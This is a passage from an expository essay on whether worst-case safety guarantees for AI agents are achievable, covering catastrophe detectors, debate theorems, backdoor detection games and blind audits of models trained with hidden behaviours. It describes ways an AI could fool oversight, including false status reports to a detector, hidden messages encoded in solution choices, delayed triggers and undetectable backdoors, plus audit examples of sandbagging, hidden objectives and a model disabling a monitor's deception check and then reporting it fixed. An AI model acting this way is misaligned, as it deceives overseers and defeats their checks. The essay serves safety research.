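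Evidence about w has to come from situations where a model recognises that an action is forbidden but has a reason to take it. OpenAI's test of how often models attack infrastructure is a good start, and outside researchers could run it on successive models at several levels of reasoning effort. According to The Decoder, METR also wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour and whether agents would go further under other conditions. If capability is enough by itself, the rate of attacks should fall from one model to the next even without training against this behaviour. OpenAI has begun training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions, so an improvement in its next models could come from this training instead of greater capability.

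## Whether catastrophe can be specified or recognised

Attacks on infrastructure are fairly easy to recognise, so OpenAI was able to count how often its agents made them. Other catastrophes are harder to recognise before they happen, yet nearly every approach to a guarantee needs a way to identify them. Adversarial training needs an overseer to label failures, a proof needs a formal property, and ARC's estimates need a catastrophe detector. A learner with a mentor doesn't need a definition, but the mentor has to know what to avoid.

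### Rules, detectors and overseers

A computer can check a written specification quickly, but the specification covers only what its writers thought of. If a company forbids its server assistant to delete or overwrite backups, the assistant could still encrypt them and lose the key. In his 2018 essay on worst-case guarantees, Christiano wrote that, at first sight, the lack of a specification looked more like a deal-breaker for verification than the amount of computation did. In a later comment on the essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah also called the lack of a specification a likely deal-breaker, unless developers combined verification with other methods.

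A learned detector can cover cases that nobody wrote down, but a smarter system may be able to fool it. The Alignment Research Center plans to deal with this by looking at why the detector C finds nothing wrong. C would first have to be good enough that the model M could fool it only by deliberately working out how. ARC would then build an explanation of why C normally returns 0 on the training inputs, and a second detector, A, would return 1 whenever C returned 0 for an unusual reason. Training would lower the average of

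max{C(M(x)), A(x)},

which penalises the model for outputs that C flags and also for outputs that pass for the wrong reason. Normally, C finds nothing wrong with the assistant's work because the backups are intact. If the assistant destroys them and sends C an old status report, C still returns 0, but A should notice the difference.

This plan needs a kind of explanation that ARC cannot yet produce, even for its 432-parameter model. It also assumes that C is right during training. If the assistant already sends false reports at that stage, they become part of the usual reason and A will miss them.

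A human overseer can judge an unforeseen case without a definition of catastrophe. But in *Human-AI Complementarity*, Bridgers, Jain, Shah and colleagues warn that people find it harder to verify AI output as tasks become more complex, and they want AI to help with the checking. In *Measuring progress on scalable oversight for large language models* (2022), Anthropic reported early results that it considered encouraging, consistent with other findings that language models can help people with difficult tasks.

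Some of the early success of assisted oversight may not last. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed earlier work in which simple forms of it seemed to succeed. The human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things that the models did not. Recchia and colleagues point out that this advantage shrinks as models become more capable.

Human mistakes matter most when people share them. If 25 judges are each wrong 20 percent of the time, independently, the majority is wrong only about once in 2,700 cases. If the same misleading argument persuades all of them, 25 judges are no better than one. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) treats human judgement as a function that gives a somewhat random answer to each question, and examines whether a procedure that consults this function is safe, including when the function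 is systematically wrong. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, suggests studying whether training should give more weight to judgements that people are confident about. This could reduce random errors, but it would make matters worse where people are confidently wrong.

Training can also concentrate a system's mistakes where its overseers are least able to notice them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes this risk for AI agents that do safety research, even if the agents are not trying to sabotage it. Suppose reviewers can spot nine out of ten kinds of flawed plan. Training that rewards their approval removes those nine kinds and leaves the tenth, so the reviewers may catch none of the remaining flaws. The paper adds that AI mistakes may not resemble human ones, and that systems with the same weights and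 training data are likely to make the same mistakes. A second AI reviewer of the same type may therefore catch few additional mistakes.

### Christiano's routes around a missing specification

In 2018 Christiano suggested three ways to use verification without a written specification. One is to verify the assistant against a slow, reliable model of the overseer. Developers would have to train this model on the overseer's judgements, so they would still face the problem of getting the model right. But they need the model only during verification, so it can be very slow. It might take an hour to evaluate a command that the assistant has to issue within a second during an intrusion. If verification succeeded, the fast assistant would be as reliable as the slow model.

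Another way is to build trusted overseers step by step. Developers start with a trusted model of a person's judgement and amplify it, for example by letting many copies work on a question together. They verify a faster model against this stronger overseer, amplify the faster model in turn, and repeat. Developers still need a first model they can trust. Christiano thought this might be easier if the model was weaker or answered only a narrow range of questions, or if developers replaced the person with a simple, explicit set of reasoning rules. Errors can also build up. If each of ten steps has an independent 1 percent chance of introducing a serious mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 10 percent.

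The third approach relaxes both the attacks and the detector, so that the attacker may use imaginary inputs, as in some proof systems. The detector then has to decide whether a command is catastrophic in a situation that may be impossible. If it is too strict, no useful assistant will pass, and if it is too lenient, the test may miss real failures. Christiano did not think any of the three approaches was satisfactory alone, and expected partial solutions that developers would have to combine with other methods.

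Shah's main objection was that most verification methods rely on a specification that can be consulted quickly and without limit. Christiano replied that an overseer somewhat slower than the model should make verification only somewhat slower, but Shah was more worried that verification would need far more judgements than training does.

Suppose training takes 100,000 judgements of ten minutes each, or about eight years of work for one person. A guarantee that takes a thousand times as many judgements would need more than 8,000 years. Shah thought the difference would be smaller if the training data already covered everything the environment could do, mainly because training itself would then take much more work.

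Christiano answered that verification might add little computation if the property is easy to satisfy and the task is hard. Shah accepted that his objection did not always hold and so was not a clear obstruction. But a property that is easy to satisfy can still be hard to check. A network with random weights will almost certainly never output the one long script that would destroy a particular company's records, yet proving this for every input could take an enormous amount of computation. Christiano's reply therefore gives little reason to expect that verification will add little computation, though it remains possible.

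### What debate can guarantee

Debate is a way to reduce the number and difficulty of human judgements. One AI system defends an answer, another challenges it, and they repeatedly narrow the dispute until a person can settle what remains. If each claim splits into two smaller ones, 20 rounds single out one of about a million basic claims, and the person judges only that one. A debater has a reason to be honest if it expects its opponent to find any false claim.

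Debate fails if neither debater can find the false claim. Suppose one debater says that a huge number is prime, and both know from a standard test that it is not. The dishonest debater divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none contains a factor. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to find out which, and that may be infeasible. This is called an obfuscated argument, and such arguments arose unplanned in early debate experiments.

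*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the challenger does not have to find the flaw. A prover splits its claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives each a probability of being true. The prover then chooses one and says whether its probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim, and a person judges the last one. The prover earns rewards for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors. In the prime number example, if there are q ranges, the estimator can give each claim a 1/q chance of being false. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it cannot gain much by disputing these probabilities.

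The theorem assumes that the prover knows how to split most questions into claims that it can answer correctly. The argument must also be stable: if the probability of error in each smaller claim is at most ε, the probability that the conclusion is wrong must be at most ρε. With d levels of splitting, the theorem states that

an honest prover's expected payoff ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1) on nearly all questions, and

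any prover's average payoff ≤ Pr[the prover is right]/ρ^(d+1) + η.

The second line holds against a suitable estimator, which can make η smaller by using more computation. A prover that is often wrong therefore earns less than an honest one. Suppose each assumption fails on at most ε/ρ^(d+1) of the questions. If training reaches an equilibrium in which the estimator responds as well as it can to the prover, the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. With ρ = 4 and five levels, guaranteeing 95 percent correct answers requires that each assumption fail on at most about one question in 410,000.

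Stability is a serious restriction for safety questions. If two thirds of the studies of a drug support it, ρ is 4 however many studies there are, because a few bad ones cannot change the majority. But a plan is usually safe only if every part of it is safe. If a claim depends on ten smaller claims that must all be true, ρ is 10. With five levels, developers may need on the order of 100,000 debates to get a useful training signal if ρ is 10, compared with about 1,000 if ρ is 4. When no sufficiently stable argument exists, the method tends to reject even true claims, which is safer than accepting false ones but could rule out many useful plans.

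The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. It constructs one with a procedure that nobody can run, because each step requires the true answers. It assumes that the final human judgement is correct, so systematic human error could still lead the debate to a wrong answer. Three additional authors found an error in the main theorem of the 2025 preprint and corrected it in time for the July 2026 version.

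Experimental support for debate is limited. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) reports that debate has improved judges' accuracy when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but not when debaters and judges had similar information. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing forms of debate can handle correlated evidence well, such as ten reassuring reports that rest on the same mistaken assumption. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that honest debaters who follow the rules may still do harm by disclosing information they should not. For example, a truthful debate about whether a server is secure could reveal how to break into it.

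### Average error and one decisive error

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe their result as average-case. It shows only that training rewards right answers on average, not that the judge can identify the right answer to every question. Reducing the average error to the level needed to guard against catastrophe would also take a great deal of computation. If ρ and d stay the same, the theorem's limit on the estimator's size grows like 1/ε². Going from 95 percent correct answers to one error in a million raises this limit by a factor of about 2.5 billion.

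Buhl and colleagues, most of them at AISI, sketch how developers could use debate where a few errors are acceptable. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a data centre with no outside connection, and returns something like a research paper. Developers then reset the data centre. Their safety case has four main claims: the agent has learned to debate well, debating well makes its answers mostly correct, continued training keeps the error rate low while the agent is in use, and the remaining errors cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

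How reassuring a low average error rate is depends on how many bad actions serious sabotage requires in one run. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent one in a thousand chance of being bad. If sabotage requires at least ten bad actions, its chance is at most about one in nine million. If one bad action is enough, the chance is 63 percent.

The calculation also depends on how the errors are distributed. An agent could behave perfectly in 9,999 runs and take ten bad actions in the next. Its error rate would be one in a million actions, but it would sabotage one run in 10,000. Buhl and colleagues allow for this by assuming that every error has the worst possible effect. They would need a limit on errors in each run, which cannot be derived from the average rate alone.

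If a single action can be catastrophic, retraining the agent after an error is too late. Buhl and colleagues hope developers could instead use debate to check proposed actions before the agent carries them out. They also suggest people may be less likely to misjudge the most severe errors. This is plausible for a command that openly erases every disk, but less plausible for a plan the agent has designed to look harmless.

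They do not consider the argument strong with current techniques. One large gap is that an agent might avoid trying certain strategies in training so that training never reinforces them, and nobody knows how to rule this out reliably. Feakins and colleagues criticise such safety cases more broadly, arguing that established industries use safety cases to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, while alignment safety cases are mostly attempts to justify a system that already exists.

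### Harm that no single output reveals

Even a perfect detector can miss a catastrophe if it judges each output separately. It may be true that

C(xₜ, M(xₜ)) = 0 for every step t, while H(all the steps together) = 1.

Suppose a detector flags any command that raises the chance of losing the company's records by more than one in a million. The server assistant issues 10,000 commands a day, and each raises the chance by one in ten million, perhaps by slightly weakening a setting. The detector flags none of them, but after a year the chance of losing the records is about 31 percent. Keeping it below 1 percent would require a detector that can flag increases of about three in a billion.

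Buhl and colleagues recognise that debate over single answers might not catch errors that are harmless separately but harmful together. *Unexploitable search*, by Pfau and Irving (2025), describes one form of this problem, which arises in tasks with many correct solutions. If the assistant can choose among 1,024 equally good configurations, each choice can carry ten bits of information. A hundred such choices could carry a message of about 125 characters to another copy of the assistant, and an honest overseer would approve every choice. Pfau and Irving propose a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and argue that at equilibrium the AI does not exploit this freedom.

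Harm can also come from many systems that each behave well. Suppose a thousand companies ask copies of the same assistant to choose a backup provider, and any provider has a one in a thousand chance of losing its data in a year. If the companies use different providers, about one company a year loses its backups. If every copy recommends the same provider, most years no company does, but about once in a thousand years they all do. Each company's risk is the same in both cases, so a guarantee about that risk would hold in both or in neither. The copies can cause this without communicating or intending harm, because they make the same choice for the same reasons.

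Judging whole histories and groups of systems is the obvious remedy, but it is difficult because there are so many combinations to check. A day's 10,000 commands contain about 50 million pairs, and some harms involve many more than two commands. Specifying outcomes avoids listing the combinations, provided that the world model includes the connections between the commands. Buhl and colleagues propose resetting an agent between runs, which limits what it can build up over time. They acknowledge that an agent might interfere with the reset, and that separate copies might coordinate without communicating because they reason alike.

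### How to test recognition

Researchers could test an overseer by training a model to get harmful plans approved in tasks where they already know which plans are harmful. They should measure the overseer's success after this training, since the easy cases will have disappeared, and the overseer should have no important knowledge that the model lacks. If overseers catch all of 3,000 independent examples, the 3/n rule bounds their miss rate at about one in a thousand for attacks of that kind. It would be more informative to find that the miss rate stays low as the model becomes more capable than its overseers, and that it falls as the harm becomes more severe.

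The most useful evidence about debate would come from training models to debate realistic safety questions with several levels of argument. Most experiments so far have used simple debates, often about the same set of reading questions. Researchers need to find out whether training approaches the equilibrium in the theorem and whether real safety arguments are stable enough. To settle the disagreement between Shah and Christiano, they could count how many judgements it takes to train models of increasing size and how many it takes to verify them.

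Tests for cumulative harm have to spread the harm across many steps or several copies of a model. One proposer of unexploitable search has suggested starting with a model that imitates code with security flaws, training it on the method's game, and measuring how often it still produces such flaws. A similar test could divide one harmful plan among a hundred copies of the server assistant, so an overseer who checks each copy separately would find nothing wrong.

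## Whether a hidden failure can always be found

An overseer who recognises every catastrophe may still miss a failure, because the model might fail only in a situation that nobody has thought of or can construct. In 2018 Christiano gave a reason to hope that developers could still discover malign failures by watching the model work on its ordinary training examples.

### Why a malign failure might leave traces in training

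Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, changes each parameter θⱼ according to its effect on the loss:

change in θⱼ = −η × (average of ∂ℓ/∂θⱼ over the training examples),

where η is a small step size. If part of a network never affects the output on any training example, all these derivatives are zero for its parameters. The loss then does nothing to shape that part, so training cannot have made it intelligent. But a malign failure takes intelligence, since an assistant needs knowledge and planning to destroy every copy of a company's records. It must therefore reuse machinery that was active in training, and developers can observe that machinery there.

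Christiano illustrated this with aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. After testing the humans' behaviour, the aliens might conclude that the humans always solve whatever they are given. If the aliens could look inside the humans' heads, they might find that the humans cooperate only because they expect to die otherwise, and would stop as soon as they had a chance to escape.

The argument does not cover networks whose weights were set by hand, or benign failures, which can come from parts of the network that training never shaped. Christiano also warned that the discussion was extremely subtle and easy to get wrong. Shah first thought Christiano was assuming that AI systems do not generalise beyond their training data. Christiano replied that he assumed only that doing well on the training data is what makes any part of a model intelligent. Shah accepted this but still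 saw transparency as extra safety, not a guarantee, because nobody can promise that the tools will reveal every failure in a form people understand.

The first step, about the derivatives, is sound, but it is less clear what developers would see. To destroy the records, the server assistant would find them with the same machinery that it uses to back them up every night, so developers who watched this machinery run would see nothing wrong. They have to find whatever would redirect it from backing up the records to destroying them.

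Christiano thought that a model which would fail under some condition must, in some sense, be testing for that condition during training. This is plausible for an assistant that waits for a certain date, because it has to check the date on every job, and an observer could notice the check even if the date never comes during training. But an assistant may fail later without having run any such check. If it aims only to keep the backup monitor showing that all is well, it may maintain the backups throughout training, then work out that tampering with the monitor is easier once the company lets it edit the monitor's files. The only sign of this failure during training is the assistant's aim, which is hard to distinguish from that of an honest assistant.

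A check may also never run during training. An assistant that waits for the factors of RSA-2048 might not test anything until it reads two numbers of the right length. Training would use its ability to multiply but might never activate its plan. The Alignment Research Center suggests that a model could also wait for an event that it predicts from obscure sociological principles. Matolcsi knew of no proposed solution for such triggers. They are so improbable under any input distribution developers write down that a training signal based on that distribution would be lost in noise.

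### When the understandable failures disappear first

Christiano warned that if developers use what they see inside a model for adversarial training, many rounds of training might remove the failures that people can understand and leave those they can't.

Suppose one training run in ten produces a malign model, and a transparency tool flags nine in ten malign models and no safe ones. If developers discard every flagged model and start again, about 1.1 percent of the models that pass are malign. If they instead retrain each flagged model until the tool stops flagging it, and the retraining only hides the problem, 10 percent of the models that pass are malign, the same share as without the tool.

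Christiano advised developers who were unsure of their methods to treat a discovered failure as a near miss and seriously rework the project. This is good but expensive advice, and a company under commercial pressure may prefer to retrain. Even a company that starts again after each failure may gradually adjust its training until the tool stops finding failures, which is the same selection process at a slower pace.

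### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Some hidden failures may be impossible for developers to find by examining a model before release. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can contain planted failures that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the network.

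The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* distinguishes static from dynamic detection. Static detection means deciding whether a model contains a hidden failure without being given any particular input. Dynamic detection means deciding, when an input arrives, whether it is a trigger. A defence may still be possible when static detection is not, because dynamic detection can be easier: whoever sends the trigger has already found it. If the factors of RSA-2048 arrive in a log file, for example, a monitor only has to detect that the assistant is processing its input in an unusual way.

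Dynamic detection has to finish before the assistant acts, and the company needs a safe way to respond to an alarm. Pausing is usually safe during routine maintenance, but it may not be during an intrusion. The monitor also needs a low rate of false alarms. If it wrongly flags one command in a thousand, a company whose assistant issues 10,000 commands a day has to review ten harmless ones each day.

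ARC hopes to recognise triggers through mechanistic anomaly detection. Its planned second catastrophe detector would use this method to flag outputs whose reason for passing is unusual. Matolcsi is more hopeful about this method than about estimating tiny probabilities. He expects it to yield useful techniques for a wider set of safety methods, but not to solve the problem in the worst case.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

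Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study dynamic detection as a game. They consider a class F of functions that answer 0 or 1, such as all networks of a certain size. The game has four steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an input distribution D and an original function f from F.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from D.
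3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from F, which must differ from f at the trigger but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall:

   f*(x*) ≠ f(x*), and Pr[f*(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε for x drawn from D.

4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

The defender sees the complete description of the function and can run it on fresh inputs from D. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some detection method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

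The random trigger is essential. An attacker who could choose the trigger could take any two functions that rarely disagree, call either one the original, and use an input on which they disagree as the trigger. The defender could not tell which function had been altered.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the result depends on d, the VC dimension of F. (For neural networks, this measure of a class's complexity is similar to the number of parameters.) Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable confidence is

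max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ(dε) means dε up to a constant factor. The defender can therefore be nearly certain of winning if ε is far below 1/d, and only then.

The defender wins by training new models to imitate the suspect one. Suppose ε is one in a million and d is 100. The defender trains many new models, each on about 200,000 of the suspect model's answers. A batch of this size has at most a 20 percent chance of containing an altered answer, so most of the new models learn only from answers the original would also have given. The new models then vote on the input in question, and the defender flags it if the majority disagrees with the suspect model. With enough votes, this method flags at most about one harmless input in a thousand and misses at most about two triggers in a thousand.

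For a class with a VC dimension of a billion, the same proof gives 99 percent confidence only if ε is below about one in 1.5 trillion. ARC argues that ε should be small compared with 1/d in practice, because altered answers would otherwise come up often in training, which would remove them. But by the 3/n rule, a billion training examples without an altered answer would show only that ε is below about three in a billion, a limit about 4,500 times higher than the proof requires. ARC notes that learning often works much better than such bounds suggest, so the method might still succeed, but the theorem would not guarantee it.

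### Defenders with limited computing power

The exact voting method takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues ask which classes a defender can protect in polynomial time, provided ε is small enough. Any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples is also efficiently defendable, because the defender can use that algorithm to train the imitators. The reverse is false, at least if every program can consult a shared random function, a setting in which Christiano and colleagues construct a class that is easy to defend but hard to learn.

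If one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist, the class of all polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable. Obfuscation here means rewriting a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. The attacker can change the program's answer on a single input, and no efficient defender can detect the change noticeably better than by flipping a coin, even when given that input. Circuits are about as expressive as neural networks, so if the assumptions hold, no efficient method of dynamic detection can work for every network. Particular kinds of network may still be defendable.

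Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, show how much structure can help. If the inputs are random bits, the defender only has to count the questions needed to reach an answer. If a tree has at most 1,000 possible endings, fewer than one random input in a million needs 30 questions or more, because each ending that deep receives at most one input in 2³⁰. If the altered tree differs from the original on at most one input in 2⁶⁰, the two trees together must need at least 60 questions to answer on the trigger. The original almost certainly needs fewer than 30, so the altered tree needs more than 30, which reveals the alteration.

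Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence, because it examines how the function reaches its answer. It needs no training and takes about as long as running the tree once. But a simple check of this type can miss an alteration to a formula. Thomas Read, also at ARC, found a formula that gives the wrong answer on a single input, even though every pattern of values that can reach any one of its parts occurs on at least one random input in eight. A defender would have to simplify the formula first to make the anomaly visible. Nobody yet knows the right way to simplify a large neural network, or the right quantity to count in one.

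### Planted failures and failures that arise in training

ARC studies planted failures as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because it recognises that it is in training. The analogy makes the defender's task too easy in one respect, because the trigger in the game is chosen at random, whereas a deceptive model's own reasoning would determine when it acts. New models trained to imitate it might also become deceptive for the same reasons. The voting method could then fail completely, since the imitators' outputs would match those of the model they were supposed to check.

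In other respects the analogy is too pessimistic. Ordinary training involves no opponent with a secret key, and ARC thinks it is rather unlikely to produce anything as precise as its cryptographic construction. Trained networks are still hard to read in a less formal sense, and that difficulty could hide a failure. But developers can observe the whole training process, whereas the defender in the game sees only its result. In ARC's negative theorem, a defender who knew the attacker's secret key could easily detect the trigger. A record of training might similarly help developers, although nobody has shown how to use one.

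*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) examines an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If training on these examples makes a model respond to a secret rule, the training procedure is a way to learn that rule, and a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure to recover it. So an attacker cannot install a rule this way if no efficient algorithm can learn it. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the rule depended on one secret position in the input, and both stayed at chance when it depended on a key that is cryptographically hard to infer.

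This is some reason to think that training on examples will not create the hardest triggers in the theory. However, Kaneko assumes that the defender has labelled examples of the trigger, which a developer looking for an unknown failure does not have. The theorem is also about reconstructing a rule, not detecting that one exists. Finally, the theorem does not rule out the RSA-2048 trigger, because that rule is easy to learn even though inputs that satisfy it are hard to produce.

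### Audits of models with hidden behaviour

Researchers can test detection methods by training a model to misbehave and asking people who do not know what the misbehaviour is to find it. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* made such models prominent in 2024. The team trained language models to behave badly when a trigger appeared, and found that standard safety training could leave the behaviour in place. It persisted most in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving the training process. Adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers better, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it, much as Christiano had feared. In discussion of the paper, one of the team added that normal safety training was highly effective on small models.

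Blind audits followed in 2025. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench* that three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its reward. Jordan and Joseph, in *Auditing games for sandbagging*, describe a harder contest in which one team built five models, some of which deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities, and a second team tried to identify them. The second team could not do so from the models' replies alone. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI agent working alone uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

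Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, January 2026). They trained three models to sabotage the company's work and included two others without that training. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model, and a researcher had two hours to study the results. In one conversation, a model asked to repair a crashing safety monitor disabled the monitor's deception detection, then reported that the monitor was fixed.

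The researcher classified all five models correctly and was over 97 percent confident about each of the three saboteurs. The agent's own summaries and scores exposed only one of them. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two but lost it when combining thousands of conversations. The result is encouraging for detecting blatant sabotage, although someone guessing at random would also get all five right one time in 32. Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide from an audit, and they consider concealment and evaluation awareness important to test next.

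AuditBench, released the following month, is larger, with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through documents that described it. They also used two methods to train the models not to admit the behaviour. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what it was hiding. The audit succeeded if any guess was right.

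The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of its attempts using ordinary conversation alone. It succeeded in 58.0 percent with the best tool, which had a second model write many openings for the target to continue as plain text. Averaged across tools, its success rate was 51.3 percent on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents. The rate was 22.2 percent on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training against confession.

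The tools most relevant to Christiano's argument, those that examine a model's internal workings, gave mixed results. On models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, they raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by between three and four percentage points. Part of the difficulty was using the evidence. One tool identified features related to programming competitions in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the investigator did not work out what this meant.

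A different tool came closer to finding an unknown trigger. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but behaved normally with everyone else, and the investigator rarely noticed. When the tool made the model write the next user message, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model. The tool worked because the trigger was common in the model's training data, an advantage it would not have with a trigger that never appeared there.

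These success rates probably overstate how easily auditors would find a failure that arose on its own. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training of this kind changes a small and readable part of a model, whereas a natural failure may be more spread out. The planted behaviours are also common, while a worst-case guarantee must cover rare failures too. If a model sabotaged one conversation in a million, 2,100 conversations would have only a 0.2 percent chance of containing an example. On the other hand, the AuditBench investigator was a small model, and a more capable one might do much better. An author at Redwood Research was unsure whether current assessments alone could reliably catch a misaligned frontier model about a year later.

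### What would settle the question

The most useful experiments would audit failures that nobody planted. Developers sometimes discover that a training run has rewarded cheating, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face incident. They could give auditors earlier versions of such a model, without mentioning the cheating, and count how often the auditors find it. If success rates match those for planted behaviours, the existing audits are a fair guide to how often auditors find unplanted ones.

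Researchers could test Christiano's argument directly by training models with rare triggers and letting auditors examine them only on training examples without the trigger. If the auditors found the failure, that would show that the model's check for the trigger, or the aim behind it, can be detected before the trigger appears. The test should include models that work out the harmful action only when an opportunity appears, since these are the hardest case for the argument. To measure whether retraining selects for failures that a detection tool misses, researchers could train a model repeatedly against one tool and then examine it with a second tool not used in training. If the second tool kept finding failures after the first had stopped, retraining would be hiding them.

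Dynamic detectors need tests on types of trigger their designers have never seen, with false-alarm rates reported alongside detection rates. Experiments can show that a detector works on such triggers but cannot rule out an undetectable one, so a guarantee would also need a theorem. ARC proposes versions of its game in which the original function must come from training on data, the attacker has limited computing power, or the defender can see a record of the attacker's computation. In the last version, the defender's position is closest to that of a developer who has watched a model train. A proof that an efficient defender can win that version for realistic networks would be a large step towards a guarantee, while a proof that no efficient defender can do so would remove much of the hope that observing training is enough.
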